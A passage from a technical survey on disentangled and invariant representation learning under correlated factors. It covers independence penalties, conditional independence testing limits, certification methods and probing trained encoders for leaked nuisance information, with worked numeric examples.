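The groups are equally large, so the average error is at least 45% and the accuracy at most 55%. By the same argument, for any binary label and any two groups, the error rates sum to at least the difference between the groups' shares of positive labels. Zhao and Gordon (2019) established this general trade-off in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

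A predictor can reach 55% accuracy by naming every thin digit correctly and answering "7" for only 5% of the thick ones, all of them real 7s. It classifies 10% of the thick digits correctly. It is far from invariant to stroke thickness, because redrawing a thin 7 with a thick pen usually changes its answer to "1".

No invariant predictor could do as well while keeping its answers independent of the pen. If digit and pen are the only causes of the image, an invariant predictor's chance of answering "7" depends only on the digit. Since 7s are much more common among thick strokes than thin ones, its answers are independent of the pen only if it answers "7" equally often for 1s and 7s, which gives an accuracy of 50%. So in this data set, a task block with both invariance and zero leakage holds no information about the digit.

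A penalty on I(z_t; n) therefore works against the prediction loss. With both measured in bits, the block z_t = s has a prediction loss of 0 and a penalty of 0.71λ, while a constant block has a prediction loss of 1 and no penalty. Once λ exceeds about 1.4, the constant block has the lower total.

A penalty on the dependence between the blocks is easier to satisfy. The intended encoder, with z_t = s and z_n = n, again has a penalty of 0.71λ. But the encoder can instead store s XOR n in the nuisance block. This bit records whether the pen is unusual for the digit. The pen is unusual in 5% of the 1s and 5% of the 7s, so the bit is independent of s. The decoder can recover the pen from the two blocks together, the predictor is always right, and the task block is invariant. The only drawback is that the nuisance block no longer reveals the pen on its own.

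That solution no longer works if training also requires z_n to predict n, as in the method of Müller and Berens. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, prove that if two factors share information and their blocks share none, at least one block must lack some information about its own factor. The proposition does not determine which block this is. With the XOR code it is the nuisance block, but a network that has to predict both factors may lose some information about the label instead.

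### VAEs trained on correlated factors

Unsupervised methods face a related conflict. The usual VAE prior has independent coordinates, so a decoder with one latent for the digit and another for the pen would generate thin 7s as often as thick ones, unlike the training data. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that a model with such a prior can exactly match the distribution of data with dependent factors only if its latents are entangled.

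The proposition uses the strict definition of disentanglement, so the Darmois construction with z_t = s, the continuous version of the XOR code, counts as "entangled". The proposition rules out strict disentanglement for a model that fits the data perfectly, but it does not rule out an invariant task block.

The models rarely found such a solution. Träuble and colleagues took three standard image sets and correlated one pair of factors in each, for example by making large objects more common at large viewing angles. They sampled combinations of the two factors from a band around a straight line, and the width of the band, σ, set the strength of the correlation. For each correlation setting they trained 180 models, covering six kinds of VAE, six penalty settings and five random seeds, for a total of 2,880 models in the unsupervised part of the study. The scores below, averaged over models,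 measure how hard it is to separate two factors in the latents.

| Image set and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 (strongest) | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes3D: object size, viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two joints of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

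Stronger correlation brought more entanglement in every dataset, but the effect was large only in Shapes3D. There, one latent typically changed size and angle together along the line of correlation, and another moved across that line. Similarly, the sum and difference of two jointly normal variables with equal variances are independent however strongly the variables are correlated, so a model trained to have independent latents can encode the sum and difference instead of the original variables. A predictor that uses either latent to judge size will also respond to the angle. The usual disentanglement scores, which average over all factors, did not reveal this entanglement.

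A small number of labels removed much of the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the two entangled latents to the two true factors, then replaced the latents with its outputs. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score for Shapes3D fell from 0.38 to 0.17 under the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 under the next strongest. More labels hardly helped. The correction needs recorded values of both the nuisance and the task factor, and the linear version fails if other latents also encode part of either factor, or if a factor has no natural order, such as colour.

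Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor worked better, often giving a perfect disentanglement score at every strength of correlation. The pairs had the same correlation, so they did not add balanced data. This result is consistent with the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues on augmented pairs, which also allows dependent factors.

### Independence within each label

Among the 7s alone, a task block that stores only the digit is constant, so it is independent of the nuisance block. Funke and colleagues therefore replace block independence with two conditions,

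I(z_t; z_n | s) = 0 and I(z_t; z_n | n) = 0.

The intended encoder meets both at no cost in the 95% example, as the first row shows. All entries are in bits.

| z_t | z_n | I(z_t; z_n) | I(z_t; z_n given s) | I(z_t; z_n given n) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s | n | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| s | s XOR n | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| s, n | n | 1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| s, n | constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on s detects a task block that also encodes which pen was used. Conditioning on n detects the XOR code in the nuisance block, which does not harm the predictor. The encoder in the last row passes both tests even though its task block encodes everything, so the method must also train z_n to predict n. Funke and colleagues do this with labels for both factors. Even then, the earlier code u XOR n, which combines the pen with an optional extra stroke, satisfies both conditions and still changes with the pen.

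Almudévar and colleagues also change the definition of disentanglement. Strawberries, for example, are usually red, so a block that encodes the type of fruit inevitably carries some information about colour. Their definition requires only that, once the block encoding a factor is known, the other blocks add no information about that factor.

To train with these conditions, Funke and colleagues set the encoder against a classifier that tells real pairs of blocks from shuffled ones, as FactorVAE does, but they shuffle only among images that share a label. They repeat this for every value of every factor, so the amount of computation grows with the number of values. In the 95% example, a batch of 128 images contains about 64 sevens, only three of them thin. An estimate from three images is unreliable, which is part of why conditional independence is hard to test.

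The shuffling also requires categories. For continuous labels and nuisances, Pogodin and colleagues proposed a kernel penalty called CIRCE in 2022. It uses a regression to remove what the label predicts about the nuisance, then penalises dependence between the task block and what remains of the nuisance. The regression is fitted once, before the encoder is trained, so errors in it carry over into the penalty.

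The conditional penalty lowers accuracy under the training correlation unless the image determines the label. Suppose one digit in ten is illegible but its stroke thickness is still visible. A predictor that uses thickness to guess those digits has an overall accuracy of 99.5%, compared with 95% for one that ignores thickness. If the correlation reverses, so that 95% of the 1s are thick, the first predictor's accuracy drops to 90.5% and the second's stays at 95%.

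Funke and colleagues calculate this trade-off exactly for two normally distributed factors with a correlation of 0.8, each observed with noise. They compare how much of the factors' variance three linear models explain. The published results correspond to noise whose variance is a tenth of each factor's.

| Training objective | Correlation 0.8, as in training | Correlation 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
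| Prediction only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Prediction with independent blocks | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Prediction with conditionally independent blocks | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Without a penalty, the model uses each factor to correct the noise in the other, which helps only while the two are correlated. A conditional independence penalty lowers performance by one percentage point on the training distribution, but performance doesn't drop when the correlation disappears. A penalty that enforces full independence performs badly with or without the correlation.

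They found the same ordering on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, using samples in which most men smile and most women do not. The network without a penalty failed to recognise 49% of non-smiling men, a rare combination in these samples. The conditional penalty reduced this to 25%, a clear improvement that still leaves many errors on images that go against the correlation. The penalty for full independence seemed to do well when the correlation was reversed, but performed poorly on data like the training set.

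All of this requires knowing which correlation to ignore. If the pen remains a reliable hint wherever the program is used, the conditional penalty discards useful evidence.

### Independent supports and rebalanced data

Roth and colleagues (2022) require only that every value of one block can occur with every value of the other, however rarely, which is a weaker condition than conditional independence. The intended encoder satisfies it in the example because thin 7s and thick 1s each make up 2.5% of the images. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, describe the penalty as a Hausdorff distance between the set of paired block representations that occur and the set of all possible combinations. The distance is large if some combination lies far from every pair that occurs.

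The condition needs no labels, but it assumes that all combinations of the true factors exist and appear during training. A batch of 64 images has a one-in-five chance of containing no thin 7, and the penalty then treats the intended encoder as if it were entangled. The condition can also easily be met without removing the nuisance. Suppose z_t holds the digit and a copy of the pen that is wrong in 1% of the images. With unlimited data, every combination occurs and the penalty is zero, but z_t still carries more than 0.9 bits of information about the pen.

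Rebalancing attacks the correlation itself. Give each image the weight

w(s, n) = p(s) p(n) / p(s, n).

In the example, the weight is 0.25/0.475 = 0.53 for thin 1s and thick 7s and 0.25/0.025 = 10 for the exceptions, thick 1s and thin 7s, so each exception counts 19 times as much as an ordinary image. Digit and pen are independent in the weighted data. The block z_t = s then contains no information about the pen, the bound on accuracy no longer applies, and even a penalty for full independence doesn't conflict with the prediction loss.

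Rebalancing the data with weights reduces the effective sample size. Among 1,000 images there are about 50 exceptions, and their large weights make an average over the whole set about as noisy as one over 190 equally weighted images. Rebalancing also requires a record of the nuisance for every image and at least some examples of every combination of task and nuisance, because weighting can't make up for a complete lack of thin 7s, for example. It removes the training incentive to use the pen as a cue, but a network may still store information about the pen in its task block, so the gain in trained models has to be measured.

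### Correlations hidden inside a class

Conditioning on the label can fail when a class contains several kinds of example, which Hu and Chen call modes. In their main illustration, the label is "walking", the modes are a stroll and a brisk walk, and the nuisance is the identity of the person wearing the sensor. If one person mostly strolls and another often walks briskly, mode and person remain correlated within the label.

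Hu and Chen also built a version of MNIST with this property. The task is to classify digits as odd or even, and the nuisance is colour, red or blue. Half of the odd digits are 3s, 90% of them red, and half are 9s, 90% of them blue. A task block that distinguishes 3s from 9s by shape alone is invariant to colour, but among the odd digits it shares 0.53 bits of information with colour, which the label-conditional penalty counts as leakage.

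They prove that if mode and nuisance are dependent within a label, label-conditional independence forces the task block to lose information about the mode or the nuisance block to lose information about the nuisance. Accuracy need not fall, because a task block that stores only whether a digit is odd or even satisfies the penalty and predicts the label perfectly. They argue for keeping the modes on practical grounds. A brisk walk looks much like running, and an encoder that represents brisk walking separately can more easily tell the two activities apart. When parts of the digits are covered, as in their images, even a good prediction of the label is more certain for some digits than for others, so removing information about the digit from the task block may reduce accuracy somewhat.

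In their experiment, the established penalties lowered accuracy even when the test data had the same correlations as the training data.

| Method | Same correlations | No correlation | Reversed correlations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | 95.4% | 88.1% | 79.2% |
| Independent blocks | 67.8% | 62.3% | 56.9% |
| Independence within each label (Funke and colleagues) | 70.9% | 65.0% | 58.5% |
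| Independent supports (Roth and colleagues) | 91.2% | 78.9% | 66.5% |
| Independence within each discovered mode (Hu and Chen) | 95.4% | 89.9% | 85.2% |

Hu and Chen attribute the low scores of the label-conditional penalty to lost mode information. But a block that held only the digit's parity would have satisfied the penalty and scored far better, so at least part of the drop probably comes from the difficulty of adversarial training or the penalty's weight. The penalty can also damage the other block. In a test with four attributes, the same method cut accuracy on an easy attribute from 0.999 to 0.525 because that attribute was correlated with the modes of another.

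CoDID conditions on modes that it discovers during training. It first trains the encoder to predict the labels and reconstruct the input. It then clusters the task blocks within each label, using a mixture of Gaussians that can add or remove clusters, and applies the shuffling penalty within each cluster. It revises the clusters periodically as training continues.

When a cluster mixes classes, task and nuisance can still be correlated within it. Suppose a cluster contains equal numbers of 3s and 9s, with three quarters of the 3s red and three quarters of the 9s blue. Red 3s make up 37.5% of the real combinations but only 25% of the shuffled ones, so the encoder can make the two sets match only by losing some information about digit or colour. CoDID therefore weights the shuffled combinations. In this example, weights of 1.5 for red 3s and blue 9s and 0.5 for red 9s and blue 3s would make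 the two sets match.

The program is not given the digits, so a small network learns the weights. It takes a trial step with the penalty, measures the encoder's errors in predicting the label and reconstructing the input, and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. Differences in the learned weights then indicate where to split a cluster. But the prediction and reconstruction errors do not measure leakage, so weights that exempt a real dependence on the nuisance from the penalty could also score well.

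Across seven data sets of images, human activity and machine faults, CoDID's accuracy averaged 7.8 percentage points higher than the best competing method on each set, and 10.3 points higher than prediction alone. On the machine faults, tested under operating conditions absent from training, it reached 90.7%, against 72.7% for prediction alone. These gains are substantial, but Hu and Chen assume, without showing, that the activity and fault data contain hidden correlations, and CoDID differs from many of its competitors in its use of reconstruction and mode prediction as well as in its condition for independence.

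The clusters were often wrong. On composite pictures of dogs, where the modes are ten breeds in each of two categories, clustering accuracy was only 0.26, yet the method had its largest gain over the best competitor on this set. Discovery of the true modes is therefore unlikely to explain that gain. The method also did not achieve invariance on the coloured digits. Its accuracy fell by ten points when the correlations reversed, and on uncorrelated test images its blocks shared more information than those of the label-conditional method (0.297 compared with 0.237).

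In a separate test on clothing images, CoDID performed worse than a version given the true modes once the random masks covered 30% or more of each image. Hu and Chen conclude that the modes cannot be identified from the data at that level of masking, which would limit any method that has to discover them by clustering.

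## How much independence can finite data establish?

Finite data can show that a task block carries information about the nuisance but, without restrictions on the encoder or the data, cannot show that it carries none. Even if the penalty is low at the end of training, dependence may be higher across all the images the encoder could receive, because the penalty is estimated from a batch and the encoder has been fitted to the training images. A test may also fail to detect dependence because it is too weak.

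### Bias and noise in a batch

The usual HSIC estimate is above zero on average even when the two blocks are independent. In a batch of N images, its average is then

((N − 1)/N²) · [E k(u, u) − E k(u, u′)] · [E l(v, v) − E l(v, v′)],

where u and u′ are the task blocks of two different images, v and v′ are their nuisance blocks, and k and l are the kernels. For fair bits compared by equality, each bracket is ½ and the average is about 1/(4N). In a batch of 100 this comes to 0.0025, which is also the true HSIC of two bits that agree in 55% of images. An engineer who reads 0.0025 on such a batch can't tell a weak leak from none. Lopez and colleagues call the bias negligible for large batches, but how large a batch has to be depends on how small a leak matters.

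Averaging over many batches reduces the noise but not the bias. The bias also pushes the encoder further toward shrinking its blocks under a fixed kernel, because the bracketed terms grow with the spread of the values even when the blocks are independent. An unbiased version of the estimate leaves out comparisons of an image with itself. It averages zero under independence, so it is often negative.

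If the blocks are dependent, the estimate typically fluctuates around the true value by an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of images, so halving the error takes four times as many images. The fluctuations shrink faster, in proportion to 1/N, if the blocks are independent.

### More coordinates, weaker signal

The 1/√N rate does not depend on the number of coordinates in the blocks. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, say this fact has led to the common misconception that kernel and distance measures work well in high dimensions. The quantities being estimated shrink as coordinates are added, and an accurate estimate does not help if the quantity is close to zero.

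Suppose that the task block has d independent normal coordinates with standard deviation 1, and that a change of scanner shifts one of them by 1. A classifier that reads this coordinate names the scanner correctly 69% of the time, however many others there are. For the kernel exp(−‖a − b‖²/(2w²)) with width w, a formula that Reddi and colleagues derive gives

MMD² = 2 (1 + 2/w²)^(−d/2) · [1 − exp(−1/(4 + 2w²))].

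| Coordinates | MMD² with w = 1 | MMD² with w = √d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.0013 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.0036 |

With a fixed kernel width w, the penalty on this leak and its gradient have both vanished by the time the number of coordinates d reaches 100, because the kernel assigns almost no similarity to any pair of images. Many programs instead set w to the median distance between samples, which makes it grow like √d. The signal then falls only like 1/d, but the random fluctuations fall more slowly, like 1/√d, so detecting the leak still takes more images as d grows.

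The median is not always a good kernel width. In simulations with normal distributions, Reddi and colleagues found that it gave the highest power (the probability of detecting a dependence that exists) of any width they tried. For Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel, the median width made MMD² shrink exponentially as d grew, and much larger widths worked better.

Distance correlation has no kernel width to set, but it also loses power as dimension grows. Reddi and colleagues added coordinates to two normal vectors while keeping their mutual information constant, and distance correlation detected the dependence less and less often. An unbiased version did no better. With a fixed number of samples, the ordinary version also approaches 1 as the number of coordinates grows, even if the vectors are independent. This happens because the distances between different images all become nearly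 equal, so the two tables of distances look alike whatever the vectors contain. A training penalty based on the ordinary version can therefore be high for long blocks even when they are independent.

Nonlinear dependence can also be hard to detect when the blocks are long. According to *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019), a test based on distance correlation has only trivial power when two high-dimensional vectors depend on each other nonlinearly and their components are uncorrelated, meaning that it reports dependence no more often than it would for independent vectors. This happens, for example, if every entry of a long nuisance block is the square of the matching entry in a normally distributed task block. Distance correlation detects such a dependence between single numbers, but its guarantee of detecting dependence with unlimited data is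 of little help when the blocks are long.

### A penalty of zero on the training images

Even if dependence is measured exactly on the training set, it can be very different on new images. Suppose an encoder can compute the nuisance n from the image and subtract any multiple of it from each coordinate of the task block. The rest of each coordinate is independent noise with the same variance as n. The penalty is the sum of squared covariances between the coordinates and n.

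Training can bring this penalty to exactly zero by setting each multiple so that the covariance vanishes on the N training images. But chance correlations between noise and nuisance in those images leave each multiple off by about 1/√N, so every coordinate has a small correlation with n on new images. Together, d coordinates explain about d/(N + d) of the variance of n. With 100 coordinates, this share is 28% for 256 training images and 0.6% for 15,600.

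A linear probe trained and scored on the same 256 images would detect no leak, because every covariance is zero there. Measuring the leak requires freezing the encoder and using images it was not trained on. If an engineer compares many values of the penalty weight λ on one set of held-out images and keeps the encoder with the lowest estimated leak, that estimate is also too optimistic. A real network can fit its training set in many more ways than this linear one, and no such simple formula gives the resulting gap between training and held-out images.

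### The permutation test

A permutation test on held-out images shows whether an estimate of dependence is larger than chance would explain. The program computes the estimate, shuffles the nuisance values among the images while leaving the task blocks in place, and computes it again. After 999 shuffles it has 1,000 values, and it reports dependence if the original is among the 50 largest.

If the task block and the nuisance are independent, every pairing of the observed values is equally likely. The original pairing is then no more likely to rank near the top than any shuffled one, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. This bound holds for every batch size, distribution and statistic, including a biased HSIC estimate. Hore, Soloff and colleagues (2026) point out that it holds for any statistic in *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity*. However, the images must be independent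 draws. Ten scans of one patient are not, so the bound is not guaranteed if they are shuffled individually.

The guarantee limits only how often a test reports dependence when there is none. Some tests keep this guarantee and also detect any given dependence once the sample is large enough, but no sample size is large enough for every dependence. For example, a block could store the pen in the thirtieth decimal place of an otherwise random number. The block would leak a full bit, but a test using a kernel of ordinary width would not detect it. A test that finds no dependence therefore rules out only the dependences it would probably have detected.

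### A leak spread over 100 coordinates

Let the task block have 100 coordinates, each the sum of a little nuisance and a lot of noise:

z_j = 0.1 n + √0.99 e_j,

where n and all the e_j are independent standard normal variables. Each coordinate has a correlation of 0.1 with n and explains 1% of its variance. In a batch of 256, a correlation has to exceed about 0.12 to be significant at the 5% level. A check of a single coordinate therefore misses the leak in 64% of batches, and when it does raise an alarm, the coordinate looks almost harmless.

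Together, the coordinates contain substantial information about the nuisance n. Averaging them shrinks the noise by a factor of ten but does not shrink the nuisance, so the average has a correlation of 0.71 with n. It explains half the variance of n, which corresponds to half a bit of information.

How well a check of the whole block works depends on how it combines the coordinates:

| Check, in a batch of 256 | If independent | With the leak |
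| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinates above the 5% threshold | 5 on average | 36 on average |
| Largest correlation, with a threshold adjusted for 100 comparisons | alarm in 5% of batches | alarm in about 95% |
| Sum of squared correlations | 0.39 on average, rarely above 0.5 | 1.4 on average |
| Share of variance explained by a regression on all coordinates | 0.39 on average, rarely above 0.5 | 0.70 on average |

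All of these checks detect the leak, but judging each coordinate on its own would be a mistake. The largest correlation is the least robust check. If the same half bit is spread over 1,000 coordinates with correlations of about 0.03, it detects the leak in fewer than one batch in five, while the sum of squared correlations still detects it almost every time. A joint HSIC with a wide kernel adds up the weak correlations in much the same way, but one with a narrow kernel would miss them.

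The same leak can also look larger or smaller than it is, depending on which images are used to score the regression. The true value is 0.50. On the batch used to fit it, the regression scores 0.70 because it also fits noise, which would produce a score of 0.39 even if the data were independent. On new images, it scores only about 0.18 because 256 images are too few to learn 100 coefficients well. A probe's weak score on new images can therefore result from training the probe on too few images.

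### A ceiling on lower bounds

An estimate in bits would be easier to interpret than an HSIC value, but there is a limit to what samples can prove about mutual information. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that turns N samples into a number B and guarantees, for every distribution, that the true mutual information is at least B with probability 0.99. They prove that for N ≥ 50, whatever the distribution,

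B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96. For 256 samples the ceiling is 16 nats, or 23 bits, and for a million samples it is 47 bits. Even if two blocks share 300 bits, no such procedure can prove more than this.

The proof rests on the birthday paradox. Mutual information between discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. Suppose that N samples are all different. They might come from a distribution with enormous entropy or from one with only about 34N² equally likely values, because N draws from that many values contain a repeat with a probability of only about 1.5%. The entropy of the smaller distribution is about 2 ln N + 3.5 nats. If the samples don't distinguish the two distributions, a lower bound that is valid for both has to stay below the smaller entropy. The full proof also covers distributions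 in which some values are common and do repeat, which makes its constant slightly larger.

The problem with MINE is the term log E[e^T], where a few very rare shuffled pairs with large T can dominate the average. A pair that occurs on average once in N draws is absent from a sample of N at least a quarter of the time. McAllester and Stratos argue informally that a trustworthy estimate must allow for such unseen pairs, which limits it to ln N nats, or 8 bits for 256 samples. They also found an error in the published proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

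The ceiling has no effect for a nuisance such as the scanner, which carries two or three bits at most. It matters for penalties between two long blocks, where the shared information can be large and a bound near its ceiling may not change when training reduces that information. A bigger obstacle is that certifying a block requires an upper bound on its leakage, even when the leak is small. McAllester and Stratos instead estimate mutual information as the difference between two entropies. This was more accurate for large values in their synthetic experiments, but the estimate is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound.

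Upper bounds are possible if both variables take a limited number of values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) bounds the total error in the observed frequencies of all combinations and converts this into an interval for the mutual information. With M combinations, the total error stays below ε with probability 1 − α if the sample size is at least

(2/ε²) ln((2^M − 2)/α).

If a task block has 10 values and there are two pens, giving 20 combinations, about 3,400 images are enough to keep the total error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. With 1,000 values and five scanners, the same guarantee takes about 694,000 images. A continuous block has no such formula unless we first round it to a limited number of values, and the guarantee then covers only the rounded block.

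### Hiding conditional dependence

When task and nuisance are correlated, the relevant condition is independence within each label. If the label is a category, this adds no difficulty in principle, because one can shuffle the nuisance among images with the same label and the permutation test remains valid. This shuffle doesn't work for a continuous label, such as a patient's age, because no two images share exactly the same value.

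Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no useful test exists for this case in general. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution that satisfies conditional independence, then it also raises an alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution that violates conditional independence. The theorem holds at every sample size, even if all variables are restricted to a bounded range.

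Suppose that z_t and the scanner n depend on each other even among patients of the same age y. The proof appends the digits of z_t to those of the age. If the age on some scale is 0.4730000000 and z_t is 0.82, the new age is 0.473000000082, which differs from the old one by less than a billionth. The new age determines z_t, so once it is known, z_t can't depend on the scanner, and the new data satisfy conditional independence. But the new data are practically indistinguishable from the old. Since the test may reject conditional independence on the new data at most 5% of the time, it can reject it hardly more often on the old data, even though they violate it.

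The theorem requires a test to be safe against every way of hiding digits, and there are countless ways, so checking one particular place is not enough. A valid test therefore needs an assumption that excludes such constructions. Shah and Peters propose a test whose validity depends on the quality of two regressions, which estimate the averages of z_t and n given the label. The test uses these estimates as predictions and checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. The main condition is that the product of the mean squared errors in estimating the two averages shrinks faster than 1/N. The test detects only dependence that leaves an average correlation between the prediction errors.

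### Why kernel tests fail in practice

Popular conditional independence tests often raise false alarms, even when nobody has hidden data in the tenth decimal place of a patient's age. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) try to explain why in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*. They study a kernel test that also uses regressions to remove what the label predicts about each variable. The test then measures the remaining dependence, giving more weight to pairs of images with similar labels.

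He and colleagues attribute false alarms mainly to regression error. If both regressions predict values that are too low for patients over 80, both prediction errors tend to be positive in that age group, so they look dependent even though the variables are not. With N test images, the threshold for an alarm shrinks like 1/N, but the false signal stays constant unless the regressions improve, so a false alarm becomes almost certain as N grows. They also prove that a valid and powerful test would exist if the true conditional averages were known, so the difficulty lies in estimating those averages.

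How close two labels must be to count as similar also matters. In one example, the correlation between the two variables is positive for some values of the label and negative for others, and it averages zero. The test of Shah and Peters cannot detect this dependence. A kernel test can, if its width on the label matches the scale on which the correlation changes sign. One can choose the width that maximises the estimated power, but this tends to select widths that sharply raised the false-alarm rate when the regressions were trained on only 200 samples. With 1,000 training samples, the false-alarm rate stayed under control.

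When the regressions and the dependence involved the same features of the label, the test raised false alarms 21% of the time and missed no real dependence. When they involved different features, it raised false alarms 10% of the time and missed real dependence 8% of the time. Both false-alarm rates are well above the usual 5%.

These problems only partly apply to training penalties. He et al. describe CIRCE, the penalty for continuous labels, as useful for training but generally much worse as a test. A training penalty only needs to push the encoder in roughly the right direction, but a low CIRCE value is not evidence that conditional independence holds.

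Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee than the one Shah and Peters require. For each conditionally independent distribution, the false-alarm rate eventually falls to 5% as the sample grows, but no single sample size is guaranteed to suffice for all distributions. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, showed that even a test with this weaker guarantee cannot eventually detect every dependence, which had been an open question. For any such test, there are dependent distributions on which the alarm rate never settles noticeably above 5%, even if only dependent distributions with smooth densities are considered.

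A test with the weaker guarantee can still have some power. Sutherland constructs one from an estimate of a dependence measure Δ that is zero exactly under conditional independence. With a threshold of 0.1, the test's probability of raising an alarm approaches 5% for Δ = 0, 24% for Δ = 0.02, and 100% for Δ of 0.1 or more. Lowering the threshold as the sample grows would detect every dependence, but for at least one conditionally independent distribution, it would also raise false alarms almost every time at some sample sizes. All of this describes the limit of unlimited data, so it gives no guarantee for a dataset of 10,000 images.

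Learned features do not remove the need for assumptions either. In *Toward Scalable and Valid Conditional Independence Testing with Spectral Representations*, Fröhlich, Kostić and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to find the features in which conditional dependence is strongest, then apply a simple test to those features on separate data. Their guarantees also hold only in the limit of infinite data, and depend on how accurately the networks learn the features.

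### What restrictions make it possible to certify

Some assumptions restore guarantees for finite samples. Hore and colleagues assume only that one variable tends to rise with the label. Suppose a task block contains a severity score that tends to increase with age, and we want to know whether the scanner also affects it. Their test can pair younger patients from scanner A with older patients from scanner B. If the scanner has no effect, the older patient should have the higher score at least as often as the younger. The test swaps the scores within randomly chosen pairs and compares the results with the original data. If younger patients score higher more often in the original data than the swapped data would lead us to expect, the test concludes that the scanner affects the score. The false-alarm rate is at most 5% for any sample size, but only if the score does tend to rise with age.

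Restricting the encoder can instead give a guarantee that covers every predictor. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) does this for fair decisions, where the nuisance is a sensitive attribute such as gender. Its encoder is a decision tree that sorts inputs into k cells and gives every input in a cell the same representation. The guarantee is an upper limit on how much more often any classifier using the representation can predict "yes" for one group than for the other. It holds with high probability for the data set at hand and requires no assumptions about the distribution of the data or the kind of classifier.

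The calculation is possible because there are only k values to consider. If p₀(i) and p₁(i) are the shares of each group in cell i, then no classifier can have a gap larger than

½ Σ_i |p₀(i) − p₁(i)|.

A classifier reaches this limit by predicting group 1 in exactly the cells where group 1 has the larger share. The program estimates the shares by counting and adds a margin for sampling error. An ordinary neural encoder with continuous outputs produces each value about once, so counting can't estimate the shares. Methods that train an adversary use its accuracy instead, but another adversary might be more accurate.

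The bound on total frequency error used for mutual information gives a rough idea of the margin, though Jovanović and colleagues use a different procedure. With 10 cells and 5,000 images for each of two pens, the margin is 0.065 at 95% confidence. If the observed gap is 0.03, no predictor can answer "7" for thick digits more than 9.5 percentage points more often than for thin ones. With 1,000 cells, the margin would be 0.53 and the certificate would be almost useless. Using few cells, however, limits what the predictor can learn about the task. On several real data sets, Jovanović and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of earlier methods, and certified limits on the gap that were sometimes lower than the gaps observed for those methods.

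If label and nuisance are correlated, a good task block cannot get a good certificate of this kind. When digit and pen agree in 95% of the images, as before, a block that stores only the digit has a gap of 0.90. The method avoids this problem if a separate certificate is computed within each label. But 10,000 such images include only 250 thin 7s, and with 10 cells the margin within the 7s grows to about 0.19.

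The certificate also applies only to new images from the same distribution as the sample, so it does not cover images from a scanner the hospital buys later. It does not establish invariance either. The earlier block that stores the digit and u XOR n has just four values and a gap of zero, so with enough images it would get an excellent certificate even though it changes with the pen.

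## How much nuisance information remains in trained models?

A new classifier trained on the task block of a finished model usually recovers some of the nuisance information, even if the model was trained with an adversary or an independence penalty. The best recent methods reduce the accuracy of such classifiers to near chance, but researchers have shown this mainly for very small blocks and with one kind of classifier.

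### Probing a frozen block

To run a probe, an engineer freezes the encoder, encodes a set of images, trains the probe on some of the images to predict n from z_t, and measures its accuracy on the rest. The engineer must then compare that accuracy with the majority rate, the share of images that have the most common nuisance value. If one scanner took 80% of the images, a probe that always predicts that scanner is right 80% of the time, so an accuracy of 82% is hardly evidence of a leak.

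Correlation between label and nuisance can make the probe's score too high or too low. In the data set where digit and pen agree in 95% of images, a probe can predict the pen with 95% accuracy from a block that stores only the digit. If the engineer trains the probe on those images but tests it on balanced ones, the probe may use only the digit and score 50%, even if the block also contains a little information about the pen. The training and test images should therefore both be balanced.

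For two equally common nuisance values, a probe with accuracy a proves that

I(z_t; n) ≥ 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

An accuracy of 85% implies a leak of at least 0.39 bits, and 56% implies at least 0.01 bits. The formula gives no upper limit on the leak, so chance accuracy shows only that this probe failed. Linear probes miss nuisances stored as an XOR of two bits. A nearest-neighbour probe, which copies the most common answer among the most similar images, misses information stored on a small scale. Suppose the first number in z_t varies over several units, and the second is 0 for women and 0.001 for men. The first number alone then determines which images are neighbours, so about half of them show men and the probe scores about 50%. A linear probe that first rescales its inputs would be right every time.

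Trying several kinds of probe and taking the highest score is therefore safer. Running the same probes on z_n, which should contain the nuisance, shows whether they can learn to predict it.

### What disentanglement scores miss

Many papers report a disentanglement score instead of a probe's accuracy. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) reviewed these scores in *Measuring Disentanglement* and tested them on artificial codes whose contents they controlled. The scores often don't measure leakage, so a model can score high and still leak nuisance information.

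The mutual information gap (MIG) for a factor is the information about it in the most informative latent number, minus the information in the second most informative, divided by the factor's entropy. Suppose one latent number takes four values and stores both the digit and the pen, one bit each, while a second is constant. The gap is 1 − 0 = 1 bit for each factor, which is the maximum. The MIG score is therefore perfect, although anything that reads the first number also receives all the nuisance information. Carbonneau and colleagues explain that MIG measures whether each factor is stored in a single latent number, but does not directly measure whether each latent number stores a single factor.

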